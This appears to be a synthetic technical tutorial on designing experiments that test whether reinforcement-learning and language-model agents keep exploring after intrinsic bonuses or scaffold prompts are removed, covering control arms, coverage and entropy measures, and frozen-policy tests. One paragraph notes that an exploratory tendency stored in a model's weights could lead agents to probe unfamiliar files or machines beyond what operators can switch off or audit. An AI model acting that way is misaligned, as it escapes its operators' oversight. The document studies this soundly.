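# Testing whether exploratory drives persist after intrinsic bonuses or scaffold prompts are removed

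## Exploration bonuses, scaffold prompts and the question of persistence

Exploration is behaviour that gives an agent information about an environment it does not yet know. It matters most in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. An agent that explores too little makes poor decisions because it lacks information, but one that never stops exploring misses rewards it could have collected. Designers often encourage exploration by adding a reward for unfamiliar situations during training or, if the agent runs on a language model, by writing an instruction to keep trying new things. The question of persistence is whether the agent keeps exploring once that reward or instruction is removed.

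### Policies, task rewards and bonuses

A policy is the learned mapping from an agent's observations, and its memory if it has one, to its actions. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a deterministic policy, which returns one action, from a stochastic policy, which gives a probability for every action. In most current systems, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A frozen policy runs with those weights fixed, so rewards cannot change it.

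The task reward, or extrinsic reward, is given for success at the assigned job, such as scoring points in a game or answering correctly. Agents struggle to learn from it when it is rare. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports on a hidden-path task in which exploring was costly. No run without an exploration bonus reached the goal in 20 million steps, so those agents never received the only reward they could have learned from. With a bonus, agents reached the goal within the first few thousand steps.

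An intrinsic bonus is a reward that the designer computes from novelty, surprise or coverage and adds during training, independently of any task. (Coverage means how much of the reachable environment an agent visits, and how evenly.) The training algorithm then works with the sum

rₜ = eₜ + β · iₜ

where eₜ is the task reward at step t, iₜ is the bonus and β is a positive weight. Designers can let the weight shrink over time, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reason to: a bonus that never fades may bias the trained policy away from the best solution of the task.

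The simplest bonuses count visits. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, used

i(x) = 1 / √(N(x) + 0.01), with β = 0.05

where N(x) is the number of earlier visits to state x. A game screen that the agent has never seen adds 0.5 to the reward, a screen it has seen once adds about 0.05, and a screen it has seen a hundred times adds 0.005. Exact counts are of little use on video-game images, which rarely repeat in every detail. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replaced N with a pseudo-count, which they derived from how far a statistical model of past screens raises its probability for x after one more look at it. They tried the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Their agent learned to pass through 15 of the rooms.

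A prediction-error bonus rests on a different regularity, namely that a neural network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce that list on the observations the agent has collected so far. The bonus is the squared error:

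i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small in a room that the agent has crossed a thousand times, because f̂ has been trained on that room repeatedly. The error spiked when the agent first picked up a torch in Montezuma's Revenge. The random target avoids a known fault of predicting the next observation, which is that the agent could earn the bonus indefinitely by watching a television showing unpredictable static. The output of f depends only on its input, so f̂ always has a definite output to learn.

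### Pretraining without a task

Some experiments begin with reward-free pretraining, in which the agent trains on the bonus alone, without eₜ. Fine-tuning then starts from the pretrained weights and uses a task reward. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) made this procedure a standard benchmark. Agents train for up to 2 million steps on one of eight intrinsic rewards, then for 100,000 steps on each of several tasks. The benchmark has twelve tasks, divided among a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm.

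*Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) lists exploratory policies among the things such pretraining can produce, along with visual representations and reusable skills. The benchmark does not separate them, because it measures task performance after fine-tuning. A high score may therefore mean that the pretrained agent explores well, or only that it has already learned to keep its balance. Laskin and colleagues mention the diversity of the data an agent collects as another possible measure, but they found it hard to develop a general way to measure it.

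### Language-model agents and their scaffolds

A language model takes in a context, which is the text it is given, and returns probabilities for the next fragment of text. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that this mapping stays fixed while the model is in use. Instructions, stored notes and search results change the input, and sampling settings change how the system draws from the output probabilities. Engineers turn such a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour as an agent: prompts, curriculum, tools, memory and feedback loop.

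*Voyager* (2023), an agent that plays Minecraft using the language model GPT-4, shows how much a scaffold can contribute to exploration. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends it, describes its parts. A curriculum agent picks the next task based on the current surroundings and inventory, an action agent writes code to carry it out, and a critic agent checks the result and sends failures back with feedback. Code that works is stored in a skill library for reuse. The action agent doesn't have to look for anything new, because the designers prompted GPT-4 to keep proposing new tasks as the curriculum agent.

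### What removal means

Exploration can enter an agent's behaviour from four places, and an experimenter has to do something different to remove it from each.

| Where exploration comes from | When it acts | What removal consists of |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal during training | When the algorithm updates the weights | Leaving out the bonus from then on; its past effect on the weights stays |
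| An outer loop that picks goals | Between one task and the next | Switching the loop off, or giving the agent one fixed goal |
| The text in the context | At every action | Deleting or replacing the text |
| The weights | At every action | Further training; there is no switch |

The rows overlap in practice. Voyager's curriculum is GPT-4 under a prompt, so switching it off removes the request for new tasks but does not change whatever in the weights made GPT-4 good at answering. Designers can also apply a bonus to a language model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) removed all task goals and rewarded agents only for covering checkpoints in the environment. The effect of a text can also move into the weights. In *SkillScaffold* (2026), agents trained with written skill descriptions later did better on tasks where those descriptions had helped, even with the descriptions switched off, but the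 experiment measured task success rather than exploration.

The most important distinction for designing an experiment is between a bonus and a prompt. A bonus is normally not an input to the policy. In the pretraining algorithm of Laskin and colleagues, the policy receives an observation and produces an action, to which the algorithm adds random noise. The algorithm uses the intrinsic reward only later, to update the weights. If an experimenter deletes the bonus and freezes the weights, the policy responds to every observation exactly as it did before, so continued exploration of the old environment would be uninformative. Removing a bonus becomes informative when the environment is new, or when training continues on task reward alone and could overwrite what the agent learned from the bonus.

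A prompt, by contrast, is part of the input. Deleting it can change the very next action. Any exploration that remains must come from the weights, random sampling or another part of the scaffold.

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) is one exception. Its agent received its previous intrinsic reward and a code for β as inputs, along with the observation. One network learned a range of behaviours, from pursuing only the task at β = 0 to exploring strongly at the highest β. Setting the code to β = 0 turns exploration off when the agent is used, much as deleting a prompt would. The switch was needed because the bonus never fades, and because exploration that training has built into the network's estimates of future reward "cannot be easily turned off".

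Training with an exploration bonus does not necessarily produce a policy that keeps exploring without it. The same room earns a large bonus early in training and almost none later, because the bonus depends on visit counts or a predictor network that the policy cannot observe. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) describes the result as a moving reward. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* that a method may discover many states during pretraining and still end with a policy that keeps to a small region. They add that covering ground without repetition generally requires a record of where the policy has been, which a policy without memory lacks. The agent of Burda and colleagues consistently found more than half the rooms of Montezuma's Revenge with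 no task reward, but that figure adds up discoveries over a whole training run with the bonus on throughout, so it does not show how widely the final policy explores.

These points are part of a wider dispute about whether agents optimize for reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" during training and does not automatically become what the trained agent values. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The point about inputs holds either way, since it follows directly from the algorithm, but what the weights have come to contain remains in dispute.

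Whether an exploratory tendency comes from the scaffold or the model's weights also determines who can switch it off, which is why the question matters for safety. If an agent probes unfamiliar files or machines because an outer loop keeps giving it new goals, the probing ends when an operator stops the loop. A tendency in the weights is present in every product that runs on the model, including products whose developers never asked for exploration and have no prompt to delete. An audit of prompts and curricula would miss it. Amin and colleagues warn that even random exploration can repeatedly select unsafe actions, particularly in robots.

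### Why an agent might still explore

If exploration survives the removal of the bonus or scaffold prompt, the agent has an exploratory disposition, which is a tendency to explore that the policy itself produces, whatever its cause. At least five explanations could fit this behaviour, and distinguishing them requires further tests.

The word "drive" suggests novelty-seeking, in which an agent chooses the unfamiliar because it is unfamiliar, even when doing so earns no task reward now or later. Instrumental exploration can look the same from outside, but the agent gathers information because it is expected to raise later task reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which the two lead to different choices. A machine has an alarm that may ring after an unknown delay or may never ring. At the start, the agent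 makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and leaves the display off, while playing keeps a display of random digits and colours running but gives up that information. An agent whose later task depends on the alarm has reason to inspect. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises a particular count bonus over 64 steps or more will always play, although the display follows a known rule and offers nothing to learn. Their proof concerns ideal policies, and trained networks may differ from these in either direction.

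Amayuelas and colleagues would set a stricter standard for language-model agents. When actions have similar value for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and it should lose that preference when the intrinsic signal disappears. By that standard, if an agent keeps exploring without a signal that had been guiding its choices, that is evidence that the exploration has some other cause.

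One such cause is habit, where the agent repeats a routine that reached new areas in training. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) reports that agents with a curiosity bonus often learned a single "interesting" trajectory towards one highly rewarded event, such as entering a new map. Repeating that trajectory looks like exploration in the same game, but it might lead nowhere in a game with a different layout.

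Leftover randomness is easy to overlook because nearly every system has it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) traces exploration in the training of language models mainly to random sampling of text fragments, together with settings that keep the probabilities spread out. If researchers remove the bonus but don't reduce the randomness of the sampling, the agent will still try varied things. *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026) describes an extreme case in which constant noise drove a model's exploration. When the researchers set the noise to zero halfway through a run, exploration fell to 1% of its earlier rate.

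Finally, the agent may have inherited the behaviour from earlier training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied a language model that searches for passages to answer questions. Before any reinforcement learning, the model already produced 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem. Training on task reward alone preserved that variety and slightly extended it. A version trained with a novelty bonus expanded its abilities less, but a hardware conflict ended that run at the eighth of ten epochs, so the comparison is weak. The evidence for the inherited variety is stronger. If the researchers had trained only the version with the bonus and then removed the bonus, they could easily have credited it with variety that was already there. A persistence experiment therefore needs a control agent with the same architecture and amount of experience, trained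 without the intrinsic bonus.

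## Choosing what to remove and what to compare with

Besides including a never-bonus control, the experimenter has to decide before the first run what to remove, what to count as exploration, and how to judge persistence from those counts. The choice of what to remove comes first because it determines which question the experiment can answer.

### Ways of removing the bonus or scaffold

The experimenter can freeze the policy and run it in an environment it wasn't trained in. If it covers more of that environment than the control does, the difference must come from what training left in the weights. This result applies only to that checkpoint and doesn't show how long the tendency would last under further training. A stochastic policy is worth running twice, once with actions sampled as in training and once with the most probable action at every step. The gap between the two runs is only a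 rough measure of how much of the exploration is random, because a policy without memory can get stuck in a loop when the sampling stops.

Continuing to train the agent on task reward alone tests whether it still explores without the bonus, but old bonuses can linger in its estimates. Many algorithms learn a value Q for each action, which predicts the total reward that will follow, and prefer actions with a high Q. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that the bonus for reaching new areas persists in Q, and that changing the weight on the bonus affects only future rewards. Such an agent may therefore keep heading for previously rewarded places for some time after the bonus stops. An experimenter who measures exploration only in that period could mistake outdated predictions for a lasting drive to explore. If the policy and the value estimate are separate networks,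 resetting the value network when the bonus is removed helps. In Q-learning, the value estimate determines the policy, so resetting one would erase the other. The experimenter can only remove the bonus from any stored experience and train until the exploration curve levels off.

A third option is to fade the bonus out by replacing the fixed weight β with a weight βₜ that shrinks to zero over a set number of steps. Fading shows how exploration depends on the current size of the bonus. If coverage falls in step with βₜ, the exploration needed constant reinforcement. If coverage falls much later or not at all, training has produced a tendency to explore that can continue without that reinforcement.

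However, the schedule can affect the result. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) varied how quickly the bonus decayed by changing how much each visit added to the count, from 0.01 to 100. Bonuses that decayed slowly disrupted training, and those that vanished quickly had too little effect on exploration. Trying two or three rates is therefore safer than relying on one.

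Many bonuses also fade on their own. In *PC-MLP* (2021), the bonus should in theory converge to zero for every state and action once the agent has fully explored. Switching off a bonus that has already reached zero has no effect, so the experimenter should log how much bonus the agent was receiving just before the removal.

One kind of fading does not test persistence at all. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, trained an exploration policy on a bonus, fixed it, and added its outputs fᵢ to the outputs fₑ of a new policy that was learning a task. For tasks that conflict with exploring, they suggest a decaying weight α:

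π(s, a) = softmax(α · fᵢ(s, a) + fₑ(s, a))

Softmax turns the summed scores into probabilities. Lowering α removes the learned exploration policy, whereas lowering β removes only the reward that shaped it.

Some agents, such as that of Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, take the bonus weight β as an input, so the experimenter can set it to zero without further training. This tests whether the network has learned to separate exploring from pursuing the task. It is weak evidence about persistence, because the network was also trained with β = 0, where task reward was its only reward. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared the ends of the range, β = 0 and β = 0.3, the policies behaved very differently on the Atari game Pitfall!. On Q*Bert, another Atari game, they seemed to converge to the same task-focused behaviour whatever the value of β. An experimenter who tried only Q*Bert would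 find no change on setting β to zero, probably because there was little exploration left to remove.

That agent also receives its previous bonus as an input, so the experimenter must either feed it zeros or keep computing the bonus only for that input. Zeros would differ from the network's training inputs, because the bonus never vanished in training. Withholding information can also change exploration by itself. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), demonstrators with part of the task information hidden covered more of the available states than fully informed ones, to make up for what they could not see. Running the test with zeros and again with the computed bonus would show whether the missing input affects the result.

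Deleting parts of a language-model agent's scaffold shows which of them produced the exploration. The weights stay the same, so this resembles a frozen-policy test with a different input. Removing one part at a time is not enough if two parts do the same job. For example, if the prompt and the curriculum both direct the agent toward new things, deleting either may change nothing, and only a run without both will show how much the agent depended on them.

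### Comparison arms

An arm is a set of runs under one condition. An experiment needs several arms besides the one that loses the bonus, because each rules out a different false conclusion.

The never-bonus control prevents the experimenter from crediting the bonus with exploration that the task reward, the architecture or the environment would have produced anyway. In Schäfer and colleagues' DeepSea task, the bonus's effect on the score depended on the size of the grid. The agent drops one row at every step and must keep moving right to reach the reward in the far corner of a square grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the standard algorithm A2C averaged a score of 0.93 without a bonus and 0.98 with a count bonus. On a 14 × 14 grid, it averaged 0.00 without the bonus and 0.94 with it. These scores measure task performance rather than exploration, but they suggest that on the smaller grid the bonus had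 very little effect that could persist. *PC-MLP* tests a range of bonus weights that includes zero, which also shows whether the chosen weight was sensible. A weight of 1 was too strong in its tasks with frequent rewards and apparently too weak in Mountain Car, where reward is rare.

Giving the control the same number of steps does not give it the same experience, because the agent with the bonus will have seen more places. The method of Schäfer and colleagues suggests a further arm that would separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of broader experience. They train one policy on task reward plus bonus, and a second on task reward alone, using the data the first collects. The second policy learns from a wide range of places without being rewarded for finding them. If it explores as much as the first policy does after the bonus is removed, broad experience is enough to explain why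 exploration persists. However, learning from another policy's data became less stable as the two policies diverged.

Tuning can also make the comparison unfair. Schäfer and colleagues warn that searching for good settings is itself a form of exploration, since the best settings may steer the agent towards the solution. Every arm should therefore get the same amount of tuning.

In reward-free pretraining, a control that never receives the bonus has no reward to learn from, so it would barely differ from an untrained network. The control could instead receive the same bonus values in shuffled order, which would preserve the size of the rewards but remove their connection with novelty.

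Comparing an agent with a random policy, which picks every action with equal probability, guards against mistaking aimless movement for exploration. Random movement can cover a lot of ground in a small environment. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) compared several exploration methods with a random policy in mazes and control tasks. Averaged over training, random runs covered about 40% of the space and runs of the best method covered 86%, but a random run covered more than a run of AdaGoal, one of the trained methods, in 14% of comparisons. Training can also make an agent explore less than a random policy in a new environment. Parisi and colleagues trained policies on several bonuses in one simulated apartment and tested them in seven unfamiliar scenes. In many of these scenes, the policies trained on established bonuses visited fewer states than a random policy.

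Comparing the trained agent with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random initial weights, keeps the experimenter from crediting training with exploration that the architecture produces by itself. An untrained network can behave differently from a random policy because its initial weights may happen to favour one action, and an agent that keeps going in one direction may travel further than one that changes direction at every step. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, so the useful comparison for language models is the model before the bonus or scaffold was introduced.

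Finally, one arm should keep learning with the bonus. Without this arm, the experimenter might blame the removal for a decline that would have happened anyway. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked an agent that received a bonus throughout training for novelty within each episode. The bonus it collected rose as it learned to explore, then fell when the task reward began to rise, which the researchers interpret as a switch from exploring to exploiting. If they had removed the bonus just as the agent found the task reward, the fall would have looked like an effect of the removal.

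The cleanest way to build this arm is to copy a saved checkpoint and continue training one copy with the bonus and the other without it, so that both start from identical weights. The experimenter can repeat this from several independent training runs and compare the copies within each pair. None of the studies above ran all these arms together, so the full set is a proposal rather than an established protocol.

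### The two-by-two design

Training with a bonus and testing with a bonus are separate factors. Crossing them gives four arms, shown here with invented figures for the number of cells visited in a grid of 100:

| | Tested with the bonus | Tested without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the bonus | 80 (bonus continued) | 46 (bonus removed) |
| Trained without the bonus | 74 (bonus added late) | 40 (never-bonus control) |

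In the right-hand column, where no bonus is present, agents trained earlier with the bonus reach 6 more cells than agents that never received it. In the top row, removing the bonus reduces the count by 34 cells. The late-bonus arm is easy to leave out, but it provides information that the other three arms cannot. Its agents have no history with the bonus, and they reach 74 cells once they start to receive it. The active bonus alone is therefore enough to produce 34 of the 40 cells by which the continued arm exceeds the never-bonus control.

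Suppose instead that the late-bonus agents visited only 50 cells. The bonus would then add 10 cells for agents without earlier bonus training and 34 for agents with it. The earlier training would have made agents much better at responding to a bonus but left only a small tendency to explore without one. An experimenter who ran only the removal arm and the never-bonus control would see the same difference of 6 cells in both cases.

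For a frozen policy that does not receive the bonus as an input, the two "tested" columns would be the same. Testing with an ordinary bonus therefore has to mean a second phase in which the agent keeps learning. With a prompt, or with an agent that receives β as an input, the experimenter can fill all four cells without changing any weights during the test.

A design with two on/off factors tests persistence only if it measures behavior after removal. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) has four conditions, formed by training with or without a learned intrinsic reward and with or without a count-based bonus. It measures the number of steps needed to learn the best policy. This shows which combination speeds up learning, but not whether exploration persists, because there is no phase after removal.

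### Measuring exploration

Whatever the measure, the experimenter should apply it to fresh runs of the saved policy, not to the training record. Pratticò and colleagues sampled 50 trajectories from a checkpoint of each method, compared them with all the data collected in pretraining, and found that the pretraining data was often more varied.

The simplest measure is the number of unique states visited. Dividing it by the number of states the agent could have reached gives coverage:

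C = N_visited / N_reachable

The denominator should exclude places the agent cannot reach from its starting point. One of Yang and colleagues' environments has three unconnected rooms, so an agent that starts in one room cannot explore the other two.

In a computer system or on the web, nobody may know the reachable total. The Chao1 estimate, which *StateCraft* (2026) uses for recorded sessions in a simulated computer, infers the number of unseen states from how many states turned up only once or twice:

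N_estimated = N_seen + f₁² / (2 · f₂)

where f₁ is the number of states seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The recordings contained 5,615 distinct states, with f₁ = 890 and f₂ = 530, which gives an estimate of about 6,362 and a coverage of 88%. The same project found that sessions opened on average only 9.6% of the folders in their file systems, with 63% coverage at the top level and about 1% at the seventh. The figures measure different things. Chao1 estimates how many states the same way of behaving would eventually turn up, and *StateCraft* warns that it does not establish coverage of everything reachable. An agent that never opens deep folders can score well on it.

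The number of unique states an agent visits depends heavily on how the experimenter defines a different state. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze in which every piece of wall changes colour at random at every step, so an agent can produce a new image each time by moving back and forth between two positions. In Pitfall!, the on-screen timer also creates new states, even within one room. The researchers avoided the problem in the maze by counting positions instead of images. Parisi and colleagues recorded the agent's true coordinates, which the agent could not see, and rounded them to the nearest 0.05. The experimenter should fix the rule for distinguishing states in advance, because a finer grid produces more "new" states from the same walk.

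Persistent movement can also inflate coverage. *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why this happens in tasks where the effects of actions add up. If an agent's random actions are independent, a step to the left often undoes a step to the right. If each random action resembles the previous one, the agent travels further and can cover more states, even without a novelty signal. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) adds that this greater coverage can help or harm learning, depending on the task. After a bonus is removed, an agent might therefore retain only a habit of moving quickly in straight lines. One could check this by adding a random policy that repeats its last action as often as the trained agent does, and comparing the arms by new states per unit of distance as well as per step.

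Coverage treats a state visited once the same as a state visited a thousand times. The entropy of state visits also takes evenness into account. If p(s) is the share of all visits that went to state s, then

H = −Σ p(s) · log p(s)

and dividing H by log N_reachable gives a score between 0 and 1. *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) uses this normalised form to compare environments of different sizes. An agent that spends 25 steps in each of four rooms has a coverage of 1 and an entropy score of 1. An agent that spends 97 steps in one room and a single step in each of the others also has a coverage of 1, but its entropy score is 0.12. The difference matters in practice. In the gridworlds of Yang and colleagues, every method reached full coverage, and only entropy told them apart. The 5,615 states in *StateCraft* had a visit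 entropy of 6.70 bits, which is what about 104 equally visited states would give.

Entropy also has weaknesses. A score that looks high may be close to what random actions achieve. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a random policy averaged 0.71, and their best method averaged 0.89. Entropy can also fall when an agent reaches more unusual places. An agent has to swing a pendulum repeatedly through the same low positions to build enough momentum to reach some others, and the entropy of Yang and colleagues' method declined only on that task.

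Pooling several runs before computing entropy creates another problem. Viteri and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which every policy that maximises visit entropy moves to a random state that reveals nothing useful and stays there. Because that state differs between runs, the pooled visits look well spread. In the orchard study, too, it was impossible to tell from the whole team's entropy which scouting policy had contributed. Computing entropy separately for each episode and then averaging avoids this problem, and also reporting the pooled figure would show whether the agent repeats the same route every time.

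Where an environment contains objects, movement tells only part of the story. Parisi and colleagues counted unique interactions, meaning actions of picking up, dropping or toggling something that change the environment in a new way:

U = number of distinct changes caused by picking up, dropping or toggling

An agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the same key in the same cell scores only 2. It could still raise its score without learning anything by dropping the key in one cell after another. Random actions will also produce some interactions wherever there are many objects. Scores are comparable only within one environment, because a room full of boxes offers more to do than an empty corridor. The score can also disagree with other measures. A policy trained on a count bonus often reached the goal in familiar environments while interacting with little, but in unfamiliar ones it interacted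 a lot and seldom reached the goal.

Off-task investigation is the closest of these measures to the everyday idea of curiosity. It records how much the agent looks into things that the task does not require:

O = off-task places or objects investigated / off-task places or objects available

The Hallway task of Schäfer and colleagues would be a suitable setting. The agent walks right along a corridor to a goal and earns further reward by staying there, while some versions have empty cells beyond the goal that give no reward. O would be the share of those cells that the agent visits after it has learned the task. The condition about learning matters because an experimenter who counted time away from the goal in the study would have mistaken a failure to learn for restlessness. Most of the standard agents moved back and forth between the goal and the cell before it, presumably because they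 rarely discovered that staying earned further reward. Random actions also raise O, so the random policy is needed here too.

Task success cannot replace any of these measures. *CIG* (2026) compared the entropy of agents' visits with their later success in MiniGrid, a family of small grid puzzles. Its own method had lower entropy than two other methods, E3B and APT, on every task but achieved the most successes in five of six comparisons. An agent can succeed by exploring a little in the right places, and success may drop after removal even if exploration does not. Since every measure misses something, it makes sense to name one as the main outcome in advance and report at least one other with different weaknesses.

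### The retention ratio

The retention ratio is the share of the bonus's effect on exploration that remains after removal:

R = (removed − never-bonus) / (bonus continued − never-bonus)

Each term is the average score of one arm on the same measure, in the same environment and after the same number of test steps. With the invented figures from the grid, the agent visits 80 cells if the bonus continues, 46 after removal and 40 if it never had the bonus:

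R = (46 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 6 / 40 = 0.15

So 15% of the effect remains. Dividing 46 by 80 would have given 58%, but most of that is exploration the agent would have done without ever receiving a bonus. R is 0 if the agent falls back to the control's level and 1 if removal makes no difference. It can also fall outside this range: if the agent visits only 36 cells after removal, R is −0.1, and training with the bonus has left it exploring slightly less than the control. Each arm needs a confidence interval, since a difference of 6 cells could be due to chance.

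R becomes unreliable when the bonus had little effect to begin with. If the scores are 42 with the bonus continued, 43 after removal and 40 for the control, R is 1.5, although the arms barely differ. The structure of the task can cause this. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* examines a task in which the agent reproduces a sequence, and proves, for a simplified version, that a broad class of bonuses leaves the best policies unchanged. The effects it measured were no larger than 0.08 in either direction. A retention ratio is not meaningful for such a task. The experimenter should set a minimum denominator beforehand and report only the raw scores if the measured denominator is smaller. Averaging each arm before dividing is also better, because a single pair of runs with almost equal scores can produce an enormous ratio.

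The denominator can also shrink during the experiment. If the bonus fades by itself, the continued arm's score moves closer to the control's, and R may rise even though the agent without the bonus is exploring no more than before. A test that is too long has a similar effect. Once the continued arm has visited all 100 cells, it cannot improve while the others catch up, and eventually every arm reaches 100 and R is undefined. A short pilot run can help find a test length at which the continued arm is still well below the maximum. Plotting all three scores over time, with R underneath, makes both problems visible.

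When the denominator is negative, R measures how much of the bonus's harm to exploration remains after removal. For example, a bonus may train the agent to repeat one rewarding route, so that the continued arm visits 30 cells and the control visits 40. If the agent visits 35 cells after the bonus is removed, R is 0.5, which means half of the harm remains.

Even a reliable R doesn't account for the other baselines. If a random policy visits 50 cells in the same test, the agent that visited 46 did worse than random, even though its R is positive. R also doesn't show why the exploration remains.

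### Predictions to write down before the run

Almost any result can be made to fit one of the rival explanations afterwards, so it is important to write down in advance what each explanation predicts in each arm and the smallest difference that will count. The table below is a starting point. "High" and "low" are relative to the other arms in the same environment, and "new layout" means one the agent did not meet in training. Novelty-seeking and instrumental exploration have similar rows, so choice and price tests are better for telling them apart. More than one explanation may be true of the same agent.

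| Explanation | Bonus removed | Never-bonus control | Random policy and untrained network | Bonus continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing persists | Falls to the level of the control | Low | Low | High |
| Novelty-seeking | Above the control in a new layout, even after the agent has mastered the task | Low | Low | High |
| Instrumental exploration | Above the control while the task reward is hard to find, then falls | Also explores if it has learned that searching pays | Low, whether or not there is a task reward | Falls less after the agent finds the task reward |
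| Habit | High in the old layout, near or below random in a new one | Low, or follows a routine of its own | No advantage in the old layout | Recovers in a new layout as learning continues |
| Leftover randomness | Near the control, and drops when sampling stops | Drops in the same way | Near the control | Higher only if the bonus adds direction |
| Behaviour inherited from earlier training | Same as the control | As high as after removal | Low with random weights, but high in the model as it stood before the bonus | At least as high as the control |
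| Old bonuses in the value estimates | High at first around places that used to pay, then falls with training on the task | Low throughout | Low | High |

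## Testing a frozen policy in a new environment

The simplest way to test persistence is to train an agent with an intrinsic bonus, stop all learning, and observe its behavior in a new environment that gives no reward.

### The procedure

1. Train the agent on the bonus and save checkpoints at regular intervals. Decide beforehand which of them to test.
2. Freeze the weights, along with anything else that learning updates, such as the running averages that many systems use to scale their inputs.
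3. Choose environments that the agent has not met, and switch off both the bonus and the task reward.
4. Run the frozen agent, the never-bonus control, a random policy and an untrained network from the same starting points for the same number of steps. If the agent trained on the bonus alone, use a control with shuffled bonus values in place of the never-bonus control.
5. Count the places each one visits and the objects it touches, and compare the counts within each environment.

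How new the environment should be depends on which explanation the experimenter wants to rule out. A memorised route won't work in a new layout, but a general habit such as picking up every key will still look like curiosity wherever there are keys. Unfamiliar kinds of object make such habits less useful, so a good set of test environments includes both new layouts and unfamiliar objects.

A test can follow the first three steps and still not show whether exploration persists if the last step measures something else, such as task completion. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained a driving agent for 500,000 steps in one simulated town without task reward. The bonus was the disagreement among eight networks' predictions of what would happen next. They then froze every parameter and ran the agent in a second town, where it completed 73.2% of its runs. Agents trained on random network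 distillation and on errors in predicting the next state completed 55.8% and 48.6%, respectively.

A run succeeded only if the car finished a fixed route without a collision, a lane crossing or a wrong turn, although the agent had no information about the route. A car that explored a side street would have failed. In pretraining, the same errors ended the episode and stopped the bonus, so the agents had an incentive to learn careful driving. The frozen test included neither a random policy nor a control trained without a bonus. The results are evidence that driving skill carried over to a new town, but they don't show that the agent explored it.

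### Why the last policy may explore little

An agent that explores well in training can still explore poorly once its policy is frozen, because most bonuses change as the agent learns. Suppose four rooms, A to D, lead off a hall, and the bonus for entering a room shrinks with every visit. The agent first learns to go to A. After a few hundred visits, the bonus for A is smaller than the bonus for B, so training shifts the policy to B, and later to C and D. The training log records 100% coverage, but that coverage came from a sequence of policies. If the experimenter freezes the last one, the agent walks to D every time and covers a quarter of the rooms.

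Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, described this kind of drift in simulated robots. They rewarded a robot arm only for movements whose results a learned model predicted badly, and left it with two cubes for 100,000 episodes. The arm first pushed the cubes around. After about 15,000 episodes it began to prefer the red cube and lift it, and by 25,000 it could pick up a cube reliably. At around 40,000 it was carrying cubes out of its workspace. At 70,000 it was balancing the cubes on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it began to move both cubes at once. A humanoid robot with the same kind of reward learned to balance, walk and sit down, then went back to walking and later to balancing.

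A frozen test of the arm would therefore have produced a different result at 30,000 episodes than at 70,000. Each of these timelines comes from a single training run, so another run might produce the behaviours in a different order. The lost behaviours were still available in old snapshots, though. Groth and colleagues saved a snapshot every 100 episodes and used five frozen snapshots at a time to help a new policy learn to lift the red cube. Snapshots from between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes helped about as much as a set of hand-designed rewards.

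Testing several checkpoints from the last part of training is safer than testing only the final one. If ten checkpoints each cover about a quarter of a new environment but together cover nearly all of it, each policy has a narrow preference, which keeps changing during training. If each checkpoint covers most of the environment by itself, training has produced a policy that explores broadly. An experimenter who picks the best checkpoint after seeing the results can't distinguish these cases.

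### Comparing the training data with the final policy

Pratticò and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of the gap by mapping what agents found in pretraining alongside what their saved policies did. Their main test environment, Middle Room, is a grid of 129 states. The agent starts in a central room connected to the surrounding rooms by narrow corridors, and each episode lasts 15 steps.

They compared their method, ROVER, with five others: random network distillation (RND), state marginal matching (SMM), unsupervised active pretraining (APT), maximum-entropy exploration (MaxEnt) and contrastive intrinsic control (CIC). The table summarises their explanation of why those five might end with a narrow policy.

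| Method | What the agent is encouraged to do | Why the last policy may be narrow |
|---|---|---|
| RND | Visit observations that a network predicts badly | A region stops paying once the network can predict it, and may pay again if the network forgets it |
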